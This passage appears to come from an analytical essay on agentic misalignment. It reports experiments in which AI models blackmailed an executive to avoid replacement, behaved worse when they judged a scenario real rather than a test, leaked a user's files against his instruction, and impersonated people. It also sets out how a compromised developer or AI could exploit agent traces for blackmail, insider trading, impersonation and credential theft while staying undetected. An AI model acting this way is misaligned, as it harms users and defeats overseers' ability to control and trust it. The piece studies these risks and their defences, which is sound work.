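| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

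When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. The models needed a motive as well as a secret. Telling them not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. With that instruction, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 37 percent of runs, down from 96 percent.

Critics usually object that the scenario is artificial, and Anthropic concedes much of this. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and closed off alternatives, for example by making the firm's CEO unreachable. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together in the text, which may have hinted to the model that it should connect them. In a real mailbox, the link between them would be one message among thousands. The rates are therefore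 almost no guide to how often an agent would blackmail someone at work, and the text version did not test whether a model could find the secret by itself.

A further experiment makes it harder to dismiss the results as play-acting. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was a test. The difference is large, although what a model writes about its situation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

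### Results on newer models

*From 8B to Frontier* repeated the blackmail scenario on 22 models from nine developers, with several versions of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed Kyle in 0 to 1 percent of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell to 64 percent when it was instructed not to endanger people.

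The low rates could reflect better values, recognition of a well-known test, or both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its replies. Anthropic has worked on the problem directly, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported progress on the original blackmail tests.

Researchers have since found other failures by looking in less familiar settings. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. In one run, the model found records of a $35,000 payment to the founder that he was hiding from investors. It passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and warned investors after he had told it to stop. Many people would sympathise with the model, but it used the contents of a user's files against him on its own judgement.

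Lynch and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent used public pressure rather than a threat to reveal a secret from his mailbox.

If a developer is compromised, the near-zero rates of recent Claude and GPT models are only limited reassurance. A hostile insider could use a model with no motives of its own, as long as it obeys. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the CEO uses a version that never refuses a request and keeps no log of their conversations. Developers do make roughly this kind of model. Anthropic trains variants that refuse less, mainly for safety tests, and generally keeps them out of its coding agent. A misaligned AI that behaved well only because it recognised the test would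 also have scored zero.

### What someone could do with the data

Blackmail is only one possible use, and the uses differ in whether they need stored traces or live access.

| Use | With stored traces | With live access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Possible if a task touched the compromising material | Possible to search the whole mailbox | The victim may report it |
| Predicting rivals and regulators | Often enough while the plans are current | The prediction stays up to date | Knowing a plan may not help to change it |
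| Trading | Possible if the trace is recent | News arrives sooner | Trades leave records |
| Impersonation | Enough to imitate someone's style | Needed to write from the real account | The recipient can check by phone |
| Entry through credentials | Possible if a key in the trace still works | Possible to look for more keys | The owner may have replaced the key |

Zero data retention would remove most of the material in the "stored traces" column, but only for tasks finished before the takeover.

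Stored traces are poorly suited to blackmail. If an agent has read one in five threads in a mailbox, a single compromising thread has a 20 percent chance of being in a trace. The real chance is probably lower, because agents open the threads they need for a work task, and few tasks require messages about a personal relationship. Alex found that exchange because its job was to oversee all of the mail.

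Each threat also risks exposing the blackmailer. If each victim has a 10 percent chance of going to an employer, the police or the press, the chance that nobody does is 35 percent with ten victims and about half a percent with 50. A blackmailer could pose as an ordinary hacker, so a report wouldn't necessarily lead investigators to the AI company. But victims who talked to each other might discover that they used the same agent. Blackmail is therefore better suited to swaying one person at a decisive moment, as in Anthropic's experiment, than to controlling a government.

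**Prediction** requires no threat, and the victim may never notice it. Suppose one manufacturer plans to ask €50 million for the buses but would accept €45 million, and its rival has offered €48 million. If the manufacturer learns of the rival's offer, it can ask €47.9 million and win, at €2.9 million above its minimum. To the city, this would look like normal competition.

A compromised developer might care more about its own regulators. If a ministry used the developer's agent to draft a licensing rule for AI, the traces could show the draft, which officials doubted it, and what concession would satisfy them. The developer's lobbyists could then offer that concession. This is the material traces are most likely to contain, because people ask office agents to work on drafts, budgets and objections. But if the minister has the votes and has made up her mind, the developer gains only time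 to prepare.

A compromised developer could also profit by **trading** on the same knowledge. A law firm's agent that helps with a takeover will see the offer price. If the shares trade at $40 and the buyer will offer $52, someone who buys $10 million of shares before the announcement could gain up to $3 million. The information is worthless for trading once it is public, so a trace from the past week is worth far more than one from last year.

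The CEO of a large company may have little need for this money, but a misaligned AI could have more use for it, since it would need funds that nobody at the company controlled. The AI would also need accounts in somebody's name, and market regulators look for well-timed trades before takeovers. Suspicious trades involving clients of many law firms could expose the AI if those firms all used the same AI provider.

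**Impersonation** requires samples of someone's writing and knowledge of their current business, and a trace contains both. An email asking the city's finance office to send the second instalment to a new bank account is more convincing if it quotes the right contract and mentions yesterday's meeting. Sending it from the official's own mailbox would require live access and permission to send. The finance office could still telephone the official to check, which is the normal defence against this kind of fraud.

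In experiments, models have impersonated people and systems without being told to. In one run of Anthropic's scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife about the affair and signed the message as an automated security system. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, posed as another employee and hinted at the affair without making an explicit threat.

**Entry through credentials** depends least on how people react. Blackmail works only if the victim gives in, and foresight helps only if it changes a negotiation, but a working key opens a system without its owner's cooperation. A compromised developer could search its stored traces for keys, as the Drift thieves searched stolen customer records. Even a firm with nothing scandalous or commercially sensitive in its mail could therefore be a useful victim.

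### Whether subtle influence would be strong enough

A compromised developer might instead give officials slightly slanted advice. If the transport official's email shows a particular fear of late deliveries, the brief could open with one bidder's delays and omit another's. Every sentence in it could still be true. Without the email, the model would have to guess which argument would work.

Anthropic expects that a model would have to do this many times, with key decision-makers and their advisers, without being obvious. In February 2026 it considered this unlikely, chiefly because it had found no sign that its model had goals that would lead it to try this. It added that governments adopt new technology cautiously and that clumsy attempts would have a fair chance of being detected. The main reason is much less reassuring if a hostile insider has changed the model.

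Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in general from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report still lists government decisions among eight pathways to catastrophe, and that Anthropic considers use outside the company less risky because there is less of it and customers are more conservative. The eight pathways do not include coercing customers with their own records. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that a developer cannot rule out all danger by ruling out eight listed pathways.

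The strength of subtle influence is hard to estimate. A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario guessed that an AI with merely superhuman political skill could not raise a CEO's odds of becoming dictator more than about tenfold without being noticed. The critic compared the AI's position to TikTok's, and doubted that TikTok could ever have put its chosen candidate in power.

Even if that guess is right, the effect of a tenfold change in the odds depends on the starting point. A CEO with a one-in-1,000 chance of ruling a country would still have only about a 1 percent chance. But if three bidders had equal chances of winning a contract, the change would raise the favoured one's from 33 percent to 83 percent. Influence far too weak to overturn a political system could therefore decide a contract, a close committee vote or the wording of a rule.

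Repeated favouritism would be easier to detect. If the developer favoured one bus manufacturer in ten such contests, that manufacturer would win about eight, rather than the three or four expected by chance. An auditor could notice that without access to any model. To stay hidden, the developer would have to influence each contest less, choose its contests carefully or spread the benefits among many firms.

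Customers could also compare advice from different developers' agents. Forethought recommends that governments use AI from several independent providers when they develop military systems, so that no single developer's secret loyalties can spread through all of them. A city could do the same by asking two companies' agents for a brief on the same bids. If only one brief mentioned the delays, the official would know to ask why. But both companies would then have received the nine mail threads, the scoring sheet and the confidential offer.
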